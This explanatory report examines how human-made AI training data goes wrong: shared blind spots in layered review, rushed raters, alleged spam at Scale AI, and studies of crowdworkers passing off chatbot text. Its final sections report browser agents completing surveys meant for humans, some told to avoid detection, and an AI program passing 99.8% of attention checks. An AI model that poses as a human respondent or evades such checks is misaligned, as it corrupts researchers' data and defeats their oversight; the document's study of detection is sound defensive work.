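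More layers of review also reject more good work. If each of three readers wrongly rejects 5% of good answers, and an answer must pass all three, about 14% of good answers will be rejected. That is roughly 1,280 of the 9,000 good answers, more than the 973 real faults that three independent readers would catch. The vendor then has to pay for rewriting or appeals, or let honest workers lose out.

A sample audit can expose faults that every earlier reviewer missed, but only if the auditor can recognise them. Suppose the vendor repairs every fault it finds and 3% of the answers in the batch are still faulty. An auditor who recognises every fault and reads 100 random answers will find at least one faulty answer about 95% of the time. An auditor with the same gaps in knowledge as the reviewers will find none, and the vendor will deliver the batch believing it is clean. Even when a perfect auditor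 finds no faults in 100 answers, that is weak evidence that the batch is clean. It gives about 95% confidence that the fault rate is below 3%, and the auditor would have to read about 300 answers to be as confident that the rate is below 1%.

Comparing reviewers with each other does not reveal faults that none of them can spot. A vendor could have two reviewers read a batch separately and estimate the total number of faults from how many they both find, much as ecologists estimate a fish population by marking one catch and counting the marked fish in a second. In the example with the wrong doses, each reviewer finds 700 faults and about 612 of these are the same, so the estimated total is 700 × 700 / 612, or about 800. This leaves out all 200 wrong doses, because neither reviewer ever finds one. The vendor can learn about those only from someone with different knowledge, or by planting wrong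 doses of its own to see whether reviewers notice.

### Why reviewers miss the same faults

Reviewers usually work from the same instructions, so a gap in the instructions affects every layer. Sometimes the instructions themselves let an error through. *Google's Bard A.I. chatbot is being trained by contractors* (Alba, 2023) described the guidelines for people rating answers from Bard, Google's chatbot at the time. One sample answer about Michael Jackson dated the film *Moonwalker* to 1983, but it came out in 1988. The guidelines acknowledged the mistake but treated it as minor. When judging helpfulness, raters did not need to do a rigorous fact check and could rely on their own knowledge or a quick web search.

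Google responded, reasonably, that some of these workers may have been rating tone or presentation rather than accuracy, and that it had other ways of improving accuracy. An answer can be helpful even if it contains one wrong date. But a second rater who follows the same guidelines will not catch the date either, so somebody else has to check the facts.

Instructions can also change faster than workers can learn them. *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*, a report by AWU-CWA and TechEquity based on a 2025 survey of 160 American data workers and interviews with 15 of them, describes a fact checker in Florida who saw three or four revisions in quick succession. The fact checker guessed that poor instructions caused 75% of all poor or unusable work. That figure is one person's impression, but if it is even half right, testing instructions on a few people first could improve a vendor's data more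 cheaply than adding another reviewer.

#### Time limits

Deadlines also make reviewers miss the same things, because people in a hurry skip whatever takes longest to check. The documents Alba saw gave some raters as little as three minutes to audit an answer. At 240 words a minute, reading a 600-word answer takes two and a half minutes, which leaves half a minute to check it. Raters without special expertise were judging answers on subjects from medication doses to state laws, and some earned only $14 an hour. Ed Stackhouse, who worked for Appen on Google projects, warned Congress in a letter that the required speed could make Bard "faulty" and "dangerous".

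Stackhouse also said an automated system flagged workers for taking too long. Google disputed this and said Appen was responsible for reviewing its employees' performance. Appen did not respond to Alba's questions, and Accenture, which also supplied workers for Bard, said it does not comment on client work.

Workers were still complaining about time limits two years later. In the 2025 survey, 69% of respondents had a target time for each task, and more than half of those said it was often too short to do the task accurately. More than 60% at least occasionally skipped tasks or passed them on because of the target. Skipping a task is more honest than rushing it, but if workers routinely skip the hard tasks, those tasks go to whoever is willing to rush them.

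The way vendors pay for time makes this worse. A rater at Telus, another vendor, described having five minutes to decide whether a YouTube video broke the rules, even if the video lasted three hours. The rater was paid for five minutes however long the decision took, so someone on $14 an hour who took ten minutes would effectively earn $7 an hour.

A former Outlier worker said that some tasks expired after an hour and then paid nothing. On one project, workers had two hours to make a chatbot misbehave and earned nothing if they failed. These rules give workers who are running out of time a strong reason to submit something, whether or not it is true.

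#### Targets and shared gaps in knowledge

Targets can have the same effect on reviewers. Suppose approving an answer takes three minutes, and rejecting one takes eight because the reviewer has to explain why. A reviewer who must finish 15 answers an hour has time to reject three. If the vendor raises the target to 18, the reviewer has time to reject only one. The approval rate rises, and a manager who looks only at that figure may conclude that the writers have improved.

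Some workers also didn't know their own targets. Only 14% of respondents to the 2025 survey said the standards for staying in good standing were completely clear, while 50% called them somewhat unclear and 36% very unclear. The former Outlier worker, an expert in business, recalled that a reviewer without that expertise had marked down a response. Managers discouraged appeals and advised doing more good work to pull up the average. This saves managers time, but the reviewer never learns about the mistake and will presumably repeat it.

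Adding reviewers from the same pool does not bring in new knowledge. A biologist with a PhD told AWU-CWA and TechEquity that a vendor had recruited experts and then given them the same work as people without advanced degrees. Google once encouraged raters to skip specialised material they lacked the expertise to judge, but in late 2024 it began encouraging them to rate the parts they understood. Under that policy, three raters without medical training could all approve the tone and grammar of a medical answer that gave the wrong dose.

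AWU-CWA is a union of workers at Google's parent company, and TechEquity also campaigns on their behalf. They recruited respondents through social media and worker networks, which probably attracted people with complaints. The survey also did not measure errors, so it gives no estimate of how much worse the data became. But the workers' accounts closely resemble those Alba heard in 2023, and both describe conditions in which several layers of review would catch far fewer errors than one would expect from so many checks.

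### Scale AI's work for Google

The fullest public account of a failure in a vendor's review process concerns Scale AI and Google. In June 2025, Inc. magazine published Sam Blum's investigation, which drew on internal Scale documents and interviews with former contractors. Landymore writes in *The AI Company Zuckerberg Just Poured $14 Billion Into* that the investigation covered March 2023 to April 2024 and a programme called "Bulba Experts", which was supposed to use specialists to train Google's AI systems.

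The programme's work often called for advanced degrees, but a former contributor said that many people on it did not have them. Remotasks, a Scale platform, supplied many of the workers. A former queue manager there, whose job was to review and approve contributors' work, said that nobody verified degrees or ran background checks.

Complaints about "spam" in the documents referred to gibberish, incorrect information and "GPT-generated thought processes". That covers low-effort work, AI-written work and possibly honest mistakes, so a count of "spam" would not show how many people were cheating.

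The former queue manager said there were too few people to track down spammers, and recalled that Scale's allocation team once "dumped 800 spammers" into the queue, where they spammed every task. In a recruitment advertisement, Scale AI describes that team's job as matching contributors with work they are qualified for and balancing the supply of workers against demand. Those aims conflict when a large client needs more experts than the vendor has. If 800 people each submit ten bad answers a day and a reviewer can read 80, the vendor needs 100 reviewers for the spam alone. The 800 figure is one person's recollection, but far fewer spammers could still overwhelm a review team.

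Former contractors said many spammers got paid, and some who lost their accounts came back using a VPN. Supervisors were advised to run submissions through ZeroGPT, a tool meant to detect text from ChatGPT.

Scale also tried excluding whole countries. Memos and guidelines called for rejecting or removing contributors from places including Egypt, Pakistan, Kenya and Venezuela. When Remotasks left Kenya in March 2024, it also cut off workers in Nigeria and Pakistan, according to Jon Gold. Kenya and Pakistan were both named in the memos, but Scale may have had other reasons for leaving. If 20% of a country's 1,000 contributors are spammers, blocking the country removes 800 honest people along with the 200 spammers, and the spammers can return through rented accounts in other countries.

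#### How much spam reached Google

Scale told Inc. that the story was full of inaccuracies and that the documents showed "clear safeguards in place to detect and remove spam before anything goes to customers".

This could be true even if everything the former contractors said is true. Scale could have paid workers for spam and then thrown it away instead of delivering it. A memo about spam is evidence that somebody noticed it, and some of the memos describe attempts to remove it.

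But having safeguards doesn't mean they worked. Suppose 30% of submissions were spam, each of three reviews caught 70% of it, and Scale discarded all the spam it caught. About 1% of the delivered data would be spam if the reviews were independent, but about 11% would be if all three missed the same spam. Internal complaints would look much the same in both cases. Former contractors described unqualified workers and overloaded reviewers, which makes the higher figure more plausible but doesn't establish the actual rate.

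A random sample of the data Google received, read by specialists who had not worked on the project, would be much better evidence. Google's records of what it rejected would also help, although they would omit any spam that Google's checks missed. The published account includes neither. Landymore speculates that the spam might help explain errors in Google's AI-written search summaries, but offers no evidence that any of it was used to train the models that write them.

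In June 2025 Meta agreed to invest $14.3 billion in Scale for a 49% stake, and Reuters reported that Google, a Scale customer, planned to leave. The deal gave Scale's customers an obvious reason to worry that a competitor might learn about their projects, so Google's plan to leave doesn't settle whether the data was good.

### How AI developers judge their vendors

OpenAI gave more specific reasons for leaving Scale. A spokesperson said that over the previous six to 12 months OpenAI had concluded that it needed more data expertise than Scale could provide (Metz, 2025, *OpenAI is phasing out Scale AI work following startup’s Meta deal*). OpenAI had begun winding down the work before Meta invested, and Scale supplied only a small fraction of OpenAI's data. Scale declined to comment.

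There are reasons to be careful in interpreting OpenAI's explanation, which came only after a competitor had bought nearly half of Scale. A week earlier, OpenAI's finance chief had signalled that the company intended to keep working with Scale. Wanting more expertise also doesn't mean that OpenAI had found errors in Scale's work. Scale had built its business on labelling text and images, and had gradually hired more people with doctorates and nursing degrees, but OpenAI was now training models to reason through hard problems. A vendor could do careful work and still lack enough experts for that kind of training. According to a person familiar with the matter, OpenAI was relying more on other suppliers, including Mercor.

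Faisal (2026) reports in *Meta-Backed Scale AI Cuts Dozens of Frontier Data Jobs in Fresh Restructuring* that in early December 2026 Scale cut dozens of jobs from its frontier data team, which works with the leading labs. Scale said it was still investing in that business and was restructuring to meet customers' changing needs. The cuts may be due to lost customers or different kinds of work, and we can't tell from them whether the data was good.

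Developers can also test purchased data directly by training on it. Huang and Wang (2026), in *AI 数据公司凶猛*, report that labs have begun to calculate the return on data they buy and to run ablations, in which they train one version of a model with a vendor's data and another without it, then compare the scores. Labs have blacklisted vendors whose data they found messy.

Developers are interested in error rates because the data can be expensive. Records of how people use software can cost 1,000 to 3,000 yuan each, so an order of 10,000 would cost 10 million to 30 million yuan. If 3% of the records were faulty, the developer would have spent 300,000 to 900,000 yuan on the faulty ones.

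An ablation has a big advantage over another round of review because it doesn't depend on a reviewer's opinion of the data. A batch can look excellent but teach a model nothing new, or contain some mistakes and still be useful. But the comparison is expensive to run, and it measures only the whole batch, so the vendor can't use it to identify which workers to retrain. Scores also vary between training runs, so a small gain may be luck unless the developer repeats the comparison. And if the developer's test has no questions about drug doses, a model trained on incorrect doses can score as well as before.

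## How much "human" data was written by AI

A written answer can pass several rounds of review even though the person paid to write it copied it from a chatbot. "AI-written" here means work produced with a language model in a way the task's rules forbid. A requester who wants opinions about drones may allow workers to use a model to correct their spelling or translate their answers. But if a worker pastes in a chatbot's answer instead, the requester learns nothing about that worker's opinion.

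Many texts are written partly by a person and partly by AI, such as when a worker types three rough notes and asks a chatbot to turn them into a paragraph. *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?* (Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues, 2026) cites research showing that even light editing by a language model can change a text's meaning and voice. The buyer usually sees only the finished text. *A Penny for Your Prompts* (Xu and Malkin, 2026) notes that researchers cannot tell whether a model tidied an answer or wrote all of it, so the paper's estimates count both.

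### Why workers use chatbots and buyers don't notice

In an experiment on Prolific described in *Prevalence and Prevention of Large Language Model Use in Crowd Work*, workers who admitted using a model took 21.9% less time than the others. That saving would raise the pay of someone who earns $1 for a four-minute summary from $15 an hour to about $19, compared with $60 if a chatbot cut the job to one minute. In Xu and Malkin's survey, suspected AI users took a median of about ten minutes, against six for everyone else, although that difference could be due to chance. Some people may use a chatbot to avoid thinking rather than to save time.

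The buyer may not notice because the text looks careful and the evidence of copying is gone. One of Xu and Malkin's participants pasted in text that included "Ask ChatGPT", the label of a pop-up in the chatbot's interface, but deleted those words before submitting. Asking workers doesn't solve the problem either. In the Prolific experiment, only 11 of the 31 people who left strong signs of AI use admitted it.

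### The first estimates, in 2023

The best-known early estimate dates from about six months after ChatGPT's release. Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and West (2023), in *Artificial Artificial Intelligence*, paid Mechanical Turk workers $1 to summarise a medical journal abstract in about 100 words, and collected 46 summaries from 44 workers. They chose a task that is laborious for people and easy for a chatbot, so their estimate was likely to be high.

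They estimated AI use as follows:

1. They took 128 summaries that people had written for the same kind of job in a study published in 2019, before ChatGPT existed, and added the 16 original abstracts as further examples of human writing.
2. They gave ChatGPT the job's instructions and had it write 320 summaries of the same abstracts.
3. They trained a classifier, a program that sorts texts into categories, to tell the two sets apart. It was right 99% of the time on summaries they had held back for testing.
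4. They ran the classifier on the 46 new summaries.
5. They compared its verdicts with a log of each worker's typing and pasting, which the classifier had not used.

The classifier rated 21 of the 46 summaries (46%) as more likely than not to be AI-written. When Veselovsky and colleagues counted only those it rated at least 98% likely, the number fell to 15 (33%). The often-quoted range of 33–46% comes from these two figures. Because there were so few summaries, the 95% confidence intervals for the two figures together span 20% to 61%.

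The log gave the classifier some support. Workers had pasted something into 41 of the summaries, but often it was a phrase from the abstract. At its stricter setting, the classifier marked as AI-written ten of the 13 pasted summaries that shared little text with the abstract, and none of the five summaries that workers had typed in full. Five is a small sample, since a classifier that wrongly flagged 45% of human summaries would still have a 5% chance of getting all five right.

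The instructions also did not mention AI, so workers who used it broke no stated rule. The estimate covers one job, in one month, on a site that has since closed.

The Prolific experiment began four to six weeks later and had 161 workers do a similar task. Estimates of AI use ranged from 33.3% to 35.4% across three ways of counting. Workers pasted text in 53% of summaries, compared with 89% on Mechanical Turk. The classifier labeled 55% of the pasted summaries as AI-written, but only 9% of the others. The larger sample makes it less likely that the first result was due to chance, but the two studies used similar tasks and classifiers, so they could share the same errors.

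### What researchers have seen and done about it

Velutharambath and colleagues surveyed 155 researchers, mostly in language technology, between August 2025 and March 2026. Of the 100 who had collected free-text answers through crowdsourcing, 44 had observed AI-written ones.

This 44% is a share of researchers, not of answers, so it could be that high even if very few workers used AI. If only 1% of workers used AI, a researcher who hired 100 would have a 63% chance of getting at least one AI user. Researchers worried about the problem were also more likely to take the survey. But many cases probably went unnoticed. Among researchers with more than five years of crowdsourcing experience, 60% had observed AI use, perhaps because they had run more studies or knew what to look for.

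The 44 researchers handled these answers in different ways, and some used more than one:

| What they did with the answers | Researchers | What they did about the workers | Researchers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Excluded them | 25 | Rejected the work | 17 |
| Kept them with a label | 12 | Blocked the worker | 17 |
| Set them aside for separate analysis | 11 | Withheld payment | 7 |
| Kept them like any other answer | 6 | Took no action | 13 |

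The six who treated the answers like any others may have passed chatbot text on to people who will take it for human writing. Rejecting suspected work risks rejecting honest work too, because the most common signs of AI use were an AI-like style and unusual speed, and an honest worker can show both. Nine of the 155 respondents said they had used AI to fill in parts of the survey, which did not forbid it.

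### Later estimates by platform

In July and August 2025, Xu and Malkin ran the same five-minute survey about drones and privacy on Prolific and Mechanical Turk. They paid $1.25 and accepted only Americans with approval ratings above 98%. They flagged people who both copied the survey's text and pasted in text from elsewhere, people who pasted something for every open-ended question, and people who said they had used AI.

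The researchers flagged four of the 50 Prolific participants (8%) and 41 of the 49 Mechanical Turk participants (83.7%). The samples are small, so the true rates could plausibly range from 2% to 19% on Prolific and from 70% to 93% on Mechanical Turk, but the gap between the platforms is still far too large to be chance. About 41% of the Mechanical Turk participants had closely related internet addresses, so the 49 accounts may have belonged to fewer than 49 people.

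A much lower estimate came out in April 2026. According to Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?* (2026), fewer than 1% of about 4,800 survey responses from 12 companies contained text that a person probably had not written. On Mechanical Turk, the figure was about 16% of 400 responses. The study tested for chatbots that complete whole surveys by themselves, so it provides little evidence about people who paste in an AI-written paragraph.

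Even the 16% may not have been chatbots. The flagged responses were inconsistent and showed poor comprehension, whereas chatbots that the researchers ran on the same survey beat humans on nearly every measure. Lead author Andrew Gordon thinks the flagged responses came from older, cruder survey bots.

Prolific funded the study, employs Gordon and built the detection tool. Sean Westwood, a political scientist who had shown in 2025 that chatbots could get through online surveys, objected that outside researchers cannot test the tool. Prolific's commercial interest is a good reason to want an independent check. The result doesn't contradict Xu and Malkin's, because the two studies counted different things.

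### Why the estimates differ

| Data | Work and platform | What counted as AI use | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2023 | Summaries, Mechanical Turk | A classifier's verdict on the text | 33–46% |
| Summer 2023 | Summaries, Prolific | A classifier's verdict on the text | 33–35% |
| July–August 2025 | Short survey, Prolific | Copying and pasting, or admitting AI use | 8% |
| July–August 2025 | Short survey, Mechanical Turk | Copying and pasting, or admitting AI use | 83.7% |
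| Published April 2026 | Surveys from 12 companies | Signs of an automated response | Under 1% |
| Published April 2026 | Survey, Mechanical Turk | Signs of an automated response | About 16% |

The lower figure for Prolific in 2025 does not show that AI use fell there, because the tasks were different. Summarising a medical abstract is tedious and takes more effort than saying how one feels about drones, and a worker can paste the instructions into a chatbot.

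Estimates vary with the method. Xu and Malkin cite a study in which 34% of participants said they used language models, and another in which up to 45% copied or pasted text. The pasting figure is an upper limit on AI use, because people also paste their own writing. Self-reports probably miss many users. None of Xu and Malkin's 150 Prolific participants, across all versions of the survey, admitted using AI, although pasting patterns had flagged some of them.

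Detection errors matter most when AI use is rare. A researcher who knows a method's error rates can correct for them:

true share = (flagged share − false positive rate) / (detection rate − false positive rate)

Xu and Malkin had no confirmed cases to test their method on, so its error rates are unknown. Modest errors could more than halve their figure for Prolific, but could not account for the high figure for Mechanical Turk. For example, if the method catches 90% of AI users and wrongly flags 5% of honest workers, the 8% it flagged on Prolific implies a true share of only about 3.5%, while the 83.7% it flagged on Mechanical Turk implies about 93%.

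### Contractors removed from OpenAI projects

All these estimates come from open platforms. For contractors who work for AI developers through vendors, the evidence is mostly internal documents and personal accounts. *People Training OpenAI's AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI* (Cox, 2026), published on the news site 404 Media on 22 September, includes some of both.

According to one internal document, OpenAI's projects can include more than 10,000 contractors. Another document sets rules for contractors who review other contractors' work and check it for AI use. Reviewers may not use AI themselves, even Grammarly or AI translation, or run AI detection tools, which the document calls unreliable. The rules tell them to judge the overall pattern of someone's work and not to tell the person why they suspect AI, because that would make AI use easier to hide.

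These rules show that the people running the projects expected AI use and were trying to stop it, but not how common it was. The rules can also be strict, since the ban on Grammarly excludes a kind of help that many researchers would accept.

The claims about dismissals come mainly from three anonymous contractors. Two said people had lost their work for using AI, and one said "tons" had been caught in a group of thousands. "Tons" could still be a small share. If a project removed 200 of its 10,000 contractors, for example, that would be 2%. That figure would also leave out anyone who used AI without being caught. One contractor said colleagues often post examples on Slack and ask whether they are AI, and that the answer is usually yes. But people post examples they already find suspicious, and the answers are only their colleagues' opinions.

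One contractor admitted using AI and shared what they presented as a termination letter citing problems with the "authenticity" of their work. They said they had "just needed a little boost" and felt no joy in the job.

Two of the contractors worked for Mercor. The company told Cox that its contracts strictly prohibit using language models to complete projects, and that it immediately removes anyone it confirms has done so. In its statement, the company did not say how many people it had removed or how it confirms a case. OpenAI declined to comment on the dismissals, according to Slashdot's *People Training OpenAI's AI Fired For Using AI To Train the AI* (2026).

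A fourth contractor, who had worked for various AI companies, said they rated answers at random or deliberately chose the worst one. They doubted that it made much difference because hundreds of other people were rating too. A search for chatbot text would not find this kind of low effort and sabotage, because it doesn't involve AI-written work.

Other raters can outvote a saboteur only if they judge the same answers, so they can't help when only one person rates each pair. Suppose three people compare each pair of answers, and each independently picks the better one 80% of the time. Their majority is right 89.6% of the time. If one of them starts choosing at random, the majority's accuracy falls to 80%, and if one always picks the worse answer, it falls to 64%.

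### When AI-written answers do harm

AI-written answers tend to be alike. In the Prolific experiment, summaries that the classifier judged AI-written scored 45.6% on a measure of similarity, compared with 27.1% for the rest. Xu and Malkin asked people whom they would most like to have dinner with. Sixteen of the 46 suspected AI users named a scientist or technologist, including six who named Alan Turing. Only one of the other 153 people named a scientist or technologist.

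But some of that difference may have other causes. Of the 46 suspected users, 41 came from Mechanical Turk, while 145 of the other 153 came from Prolific, so the comparison is largely between two platforms. The same problem affects another of Xu and Malkin's results, that only 67% of suspected users passed a comprehension check, against 91% of the others. Current chatbots answered that question correctly, so the people who failed probably answered it themselves without reading carefully.

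Workers who get similar answers from a chatbot can reverse a survey's result. Suppose 60% of people prefer a blunt chatbot and 40% a gentle one. If a third of the workers in a survey ask a chatbot which to pick, and it always picks the gentle one, 60% of the survey's answers will favor the gentle one. Hiring more workers will not help if the same share of them use the chatbot. A developer that trains on the result will make its model gentler than most people want.

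Workers who use the same chatbot share its mistakes, so voting catches fewer errors. The problem is worse if they use the model that the developer wants them to check. Suppose a model gives the wrong dose of a drug and a rater asks the same model whether the dose is right. If it repeats its mistake, the developer receives what looks like human confirmation.

A worker hired to write the answers that a model learns from may copy them from a chatbot. If the chatbot is a competitor's, the developer's model learns the competitor's phrasing and mistakes as examples of ideal human writing. If it is the developer's own, the new model mostly learns to do what the old one already did. At $45 an hour, a response that takes three hours costs $135, and the developer could have got the text directly from the chatbot for far less.

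Training repeatedly on AI-generated text can also make models worse, an effect called model collapse, but a few copied answers in a large batch are unlikely to cause it. When developers train on AI-generated text deliberately, they know which text it is and can choose the model and filter its output. They can't do this when workers submit AI-written answers as their own.

### When AI help makes the data better

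AI-assisted answers can be better than unaided ones. In the Prolific experiment, summaries the classifier labelled as AI-written kept 40.1% of the abstracts' key terms, compared with 31.2% for the others. Earlier research found that this measure closely tracked people's judgements of quality, although a summary can keep all the right terms and still get a number wrong.

Whether this improvement is useful depends on what the buyer wants. The summarising job came from a study of how information gets lost as people pass it on. For that purpose, a chatbot's fuller summary would have been worse than a person's incomplete one, because the researchers wanted to measure the losses. A buyer who simply needed good summaries would have preferred the chatbot's.

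But that buyer might not need a crowd at all. In Velutharambath and colleagues' survey, 14 of the 120 researchers who gave a view said AI use was never acceptable in crowdsourcing, often because a requester who is satisfied with AI output has no reason to hire people. This is a good argument against paying for unedited chatbot text, but it is weaker when the worker adds something. A pharmacist who drafts an answer with a chatbot and then corrects the dose has supplied what the developer was missing. AI translation can also help people contribute if they know the subject but write poor English.

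About half of the 120 researchers thought AI help could sometimes be acceptable. The most common example was polishing grammar, which 22 mentioned. Some also accepted it for factual questions or for workers who check a model's draft. But a few warned that AI use is especially harmful in languages with little written data, where the purpose of a dataset may be to record how people really write.

*Prevalence and Prevention of Large Language Model Use in Crowd Work* suggests that researchers ask whether they need to know what people actually do or think, and whether the variety of answers matters. If so, as with preference ratings or attitude surveys, AI-written answers do the most damage. When the task is to name the colour of a car, correct AI answers do little harm unless the requester is counting on several independent opinions. When an expert is asked to write a model answer, the harm depends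 on whether the expert checked and improved the AI's draft, which may not be clear from the finished text.

A requester who allows some AI help can ask workers to say how they used it, then compare the AI-assisted answers with the rest. Nine of the 44 researchers who had seen AI use knew about it because workers had told them voluntarily. But workers have good reason to keep quiet if they expect to lose their pay or their place on a project for admitting AI use.

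## Detecting and deterring AI-written work

Few workers volunteer that they used a chatbot, so requesters try to discourage AI use beforehand or look for signs of it afterwards. Efforts to discourage it affect everyone on a job, including people who would never have cheated, while detection singles out individuals, some of whom will be innocent.

### Requests and obstacles

The easiest measure is to ask workers not to use AI. Requesters can also make AI less convenient to use by blocking copy and paste or showing the source text as an image. These measures don't identify workers who used AI anyway, but some requesters also ask workers at the end whether they did.

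*Prevalence and Prevention of Large Language Model Use in Crowd Work* tested these measures on Prolific in July 2023. The researchers randomly divided 720 workers summarising medical abstracts into nine groups. The indirect request was to summarise the abstract "in your own words", while the direct one told workers not to use ChatGPT or other AI models. A classifier then estimated how many workers in each group had used AI.

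| Request | No obstacle | Abstract shown as an image | Copy and paste blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 27.6% | 21.5% | 24.1% |
| Indirect | 28.5% | 19.8% | 19.3% |
| Direct | 24.0% | 15.9% | 15.8% |

A direct request combined with either obstacle cut estimated AI use by more than 40%, but about one worker in six still seemed to use it. Averaged across the table, the direct request lowered AI use by about six percentage points and each obstacle by seven or eight. The indirect request made no clear difference. Each group had only about 80 people, so each group's figure is rough.

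The direct request may have reduced admissions of AI use more than AI use itself. Among workers who faced no obstacle, the classifier's estimate of AI use fell only from 27.6% to 24.0% with the request, while the share who admitted using ChatGPT fell from 15.8% to 3.0%. A requester who relied on admissions would have concluded that few workers still used it.

The direct request also reduced the share of the abstracts' key terms that workers kept in their summaries, by 5.8%. Some of that drop could reflect fewer AI-written summaries, which tended to keep more terms. But an earlier version of *Prevalence and Prevention of Large Language Model Use in Crowd Work* found a similar drop, 6.2%, among summaries the classifier judged to be human. The researchers suspect that workers became reluctant to copy phrases from the abstract, even though doing so is a normal way to summarise.

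*Introducing authenticity checks* (Haycraft Mee, 2026) reports a bigger effect from requests in Prolific's internal tests, where clear reminders in the question itself cut AI use by 61%. It gives no further details of those tests. Xu and Malkin asked 50 Prolific participants to agree to complete their drone survey without AI. Their detection rules flagged none of these people, compared with four of the 50 who got no such request. If the request had no effect, a split that uneven would still happen about 12% of the time. Xu and Malkin recommend asking anyway, because it might have some effect and it reminds participants what the researchers expect.

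Xu and Malkin also tested whether a longer survey would tempt more people to use AI. They doubled the length to ten minutes and the pay to $2.50, and flagged only one of 50 Prolific participants. This gives some reassurance about short surveys, but a three-hour writing job is much longer.

Blocking copy and paste worked badly on Mechanical Turk, where it replaced some AI-written answers with useless human ones. Xu and Malkin tried it with 51 workers and estimated that at least 27.5% of them had used AI, compared with 83.7% when pasting was allowed. The usual detection rules depend on pasting, so the researchers had to inspect each response instead, which makes the two figures hard to compare. They also judged 29.4% of the responses very poor. Some people answered open-ended questions with "yes" or "no", and one answered "traffic jam" to a question about data policies.

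Xu and Malkin therefore advise researchers to keep allowing pasting, though they think a ban might work better on other platforms. A ban also removes one of the best signs of AI use and inconveniences honest people who draft their answers elsewhere. Showing text as an image shuts out workers who rely on screen readers. It also probably deters fewer people than it did in July 2023, because ChatGPT has been able to read images since September of that year.

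### Logs of typing and pasting

A script on a survey page can record typing, pasting, mouse movements and switches to other browser tabs. These logs show how an answer got onto the page, so they can raise suspicion even when the writing looks human.

Pasting alone is weak evidence of AI use. Among Xu and Malkin's participants who were able to paste, 30.7% copied or pasted something at least once. People do this to look up unfamiliar terms or move their own sentences around. The researchers therefore looked for copying and pasting together, and ignored anything shorter than ten words. Their other rule flagged anyone who pasted something for every open-ended question. That would also flag an honest person who wrote the answers in a word processor, so they suggest telling participants not to use one.

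That advice is hard to apply to expert work. A specialist who spends three hours on a rubric will probably draft it in another program and consult several sources. Prolific's check for AI-written text looks at 15 behaviours, such as pasting and tab-switching. Haycraft Mee warns that it will unfairly flag people whose task requires outside sources. Logs of such behaviour are therefore much better suited to short survey answers than to the long answers AI developers buy from professionals.

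Other signals in the logs were weaker. Xu and Malkin tried flagging everyone who switched tabs at least as often as there were open-ended questions. This matched their main rules for 79.9% of the 199 people, but flagging nobody would have matched for 76.9%, because the main rules had cleared 153 of them. The number of mouse clicks was almost the same for suspected AI users and everyone else.

Unusual timing can also cause false alarms. In early 2026, Van der Stigchel and colleagues suggested that bots might have entered one of their Prolific datasets, based on patterns in response times. Chetverikov replied in *Online behavioral studies are safe for now* that unusual response times do not imply bots. The original team accepted in *Online behavioral studies are vulnerable to agentic AI* that its markers were not enough to establish that bots were present.

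In *Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding across online survey platforms*, Zhang, Walatka and colleagues (2026) give the best evidence that log-based checks can avoid flagging honest people. They had 211 people take a survey in person. Their typing test, which looks for unnaturally fast or regular typing, too few keystrokes, and suspicious pasting, flagged none of them. With a sample that size, the actual false positive rate could still be as high as 1.4%. It may also be higher at home, where people are freer to paste from their own notes.

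### Judging the writing

Text classifiers flag writing that has the style of a language model. An honest worker who writes formal, orderly prose can have the same style, and Xu and Malkin cite research showing that people have begun to use words typical of chatbots.

General-purpose detectors have performed poorly on survey answers. Lebrun, Temtsin and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting the corruption of online questionnaires by artificial intelligence*, called the automatic systems they tried "completely unusable". That result is old, but Xu and Malkin cite other work in which even leading detectors were unreliable in realistic conditions. Survey answers are also short, which leaves a classifier little text to analyze.

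A classifier trained for one job can do much better, as Veselovsky and colleagues' did on medical summaries. But the similar classifier used on Prolific flagged 9% of the summaries with no pasted text, which would be its false positive rate if those workers had all written their own summaries. A requester would also need a large set of examples written by people for each new job, preferably from before ChatGPT, and would have to retrain the classifier as chatbots change.

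People can also judge whether an AI wrote a text, but they make mistakes too. Participants in Lebrun and colleagues' study were right 76% of the time.

In Xu and Malkin's study, two researchers rated how likely each response was to be AI-written, and they agreed fairly well. Of the people they suspected, 80% had also broken the copying and pasting rules or admitted using AI. They cleared 11 people the rules had flagged and suspected six the rules had not. Most of those six were on Prolific, where answers were generally better, so if the rules were right, careful writing may itself have looked suspicious. No cases were confirmed, so these figures show only how well two uncertain methods agree.

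Suspected AI users answer some questions in a different style from other respondents. When Xu and Malkin asked for the shape of a red ball, 80.4% of suspected AI users described it as a sphere or spherical, while 68.6% of the others said it was round or a circle. Suspected AI users were also far more likely to write more than one word. Such a question can help a requester decide which responses to read closely, but "sphere" is a good answer and doesn't prove that anyone cheated.

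### Programs that complete whole surveys

A browser agent is an AI program that can read web pages, click and type on its own. Xu and Malkin found no sign of agents among their participants in 2025, when few were available. In February 2026 they ran three commercial agents through the drone survey 270 times in total, with 30 attempts by each agent at each of three versions. The instructions ranged from filling out the survey to filling it out without being detected.

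| Version of the survey | Claude finished | Gemini finished | Perplexity finished |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 17 of 30 | 0 of 30 | 21 of 30 |
| Asked people not to use AI | 0 of 30 | 0 of 30 | 7 of 30 |
| Copy and paste blocked | 18 of 30 | 0 of 30 | 0 of 30 |

The request worked better on agents than it had on people. Gemini refused even the ordinary version, because the consent form showed that the researchers wanted real human responses. Agents told to avoid detection finished less often than the others. Agents disclosed AI use in 61 of the 63 completed surveys, though they named the wrong AI in two of those. These were commercial products with default settings, and a program built to cheat might disclose its AI use less often.

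*The Potential Existential Threat of Large Language Models to Online Survey Research* (Westwood, 2025) tested an AI program that answers online surveys. The program passed 99.8% of standard attention checks, making ten mistakes in 6,000 trials (20 questions, 300 times each), so passing these checks no longer shows that a respondent is human. 404 Media's *A Researcher Made an AI That Completely Breaks the Online Surveys* reported that the program "evaded detection 99.8 percent of the time". That claim is much broader than the result, because the figure doesn't cover whether a platform would have noticed the program on a live survey.

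Survey companies and some researchers made that objection. Rothschild, Barari and colleagues (2026), in *Reply to Westwood*, distinguish between a person who gets help from a chatbot, a person who sends an agent to a survey, and an agent that keeps its own account on a platform and finds surveys by itself. They argue that Westwood demonstrated only the second, and that platforms also check identities, devices and each account's history. They also criticise Westwood for withholding the code, though releasing it would have helped cheats as well as researchers. One of the five authors works for Prolific and another used to advise it.

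Leib Litman, a co-founder of CloudResearch, said the company could identify agents with "pretty much 100% accuracy", according to the Association for Psychological Science's *The Biggest Threat to Online Data Collection Is Humans, Not Bots*. But Westwood said in the same article that detection code catches AI use only in very narrow situations.

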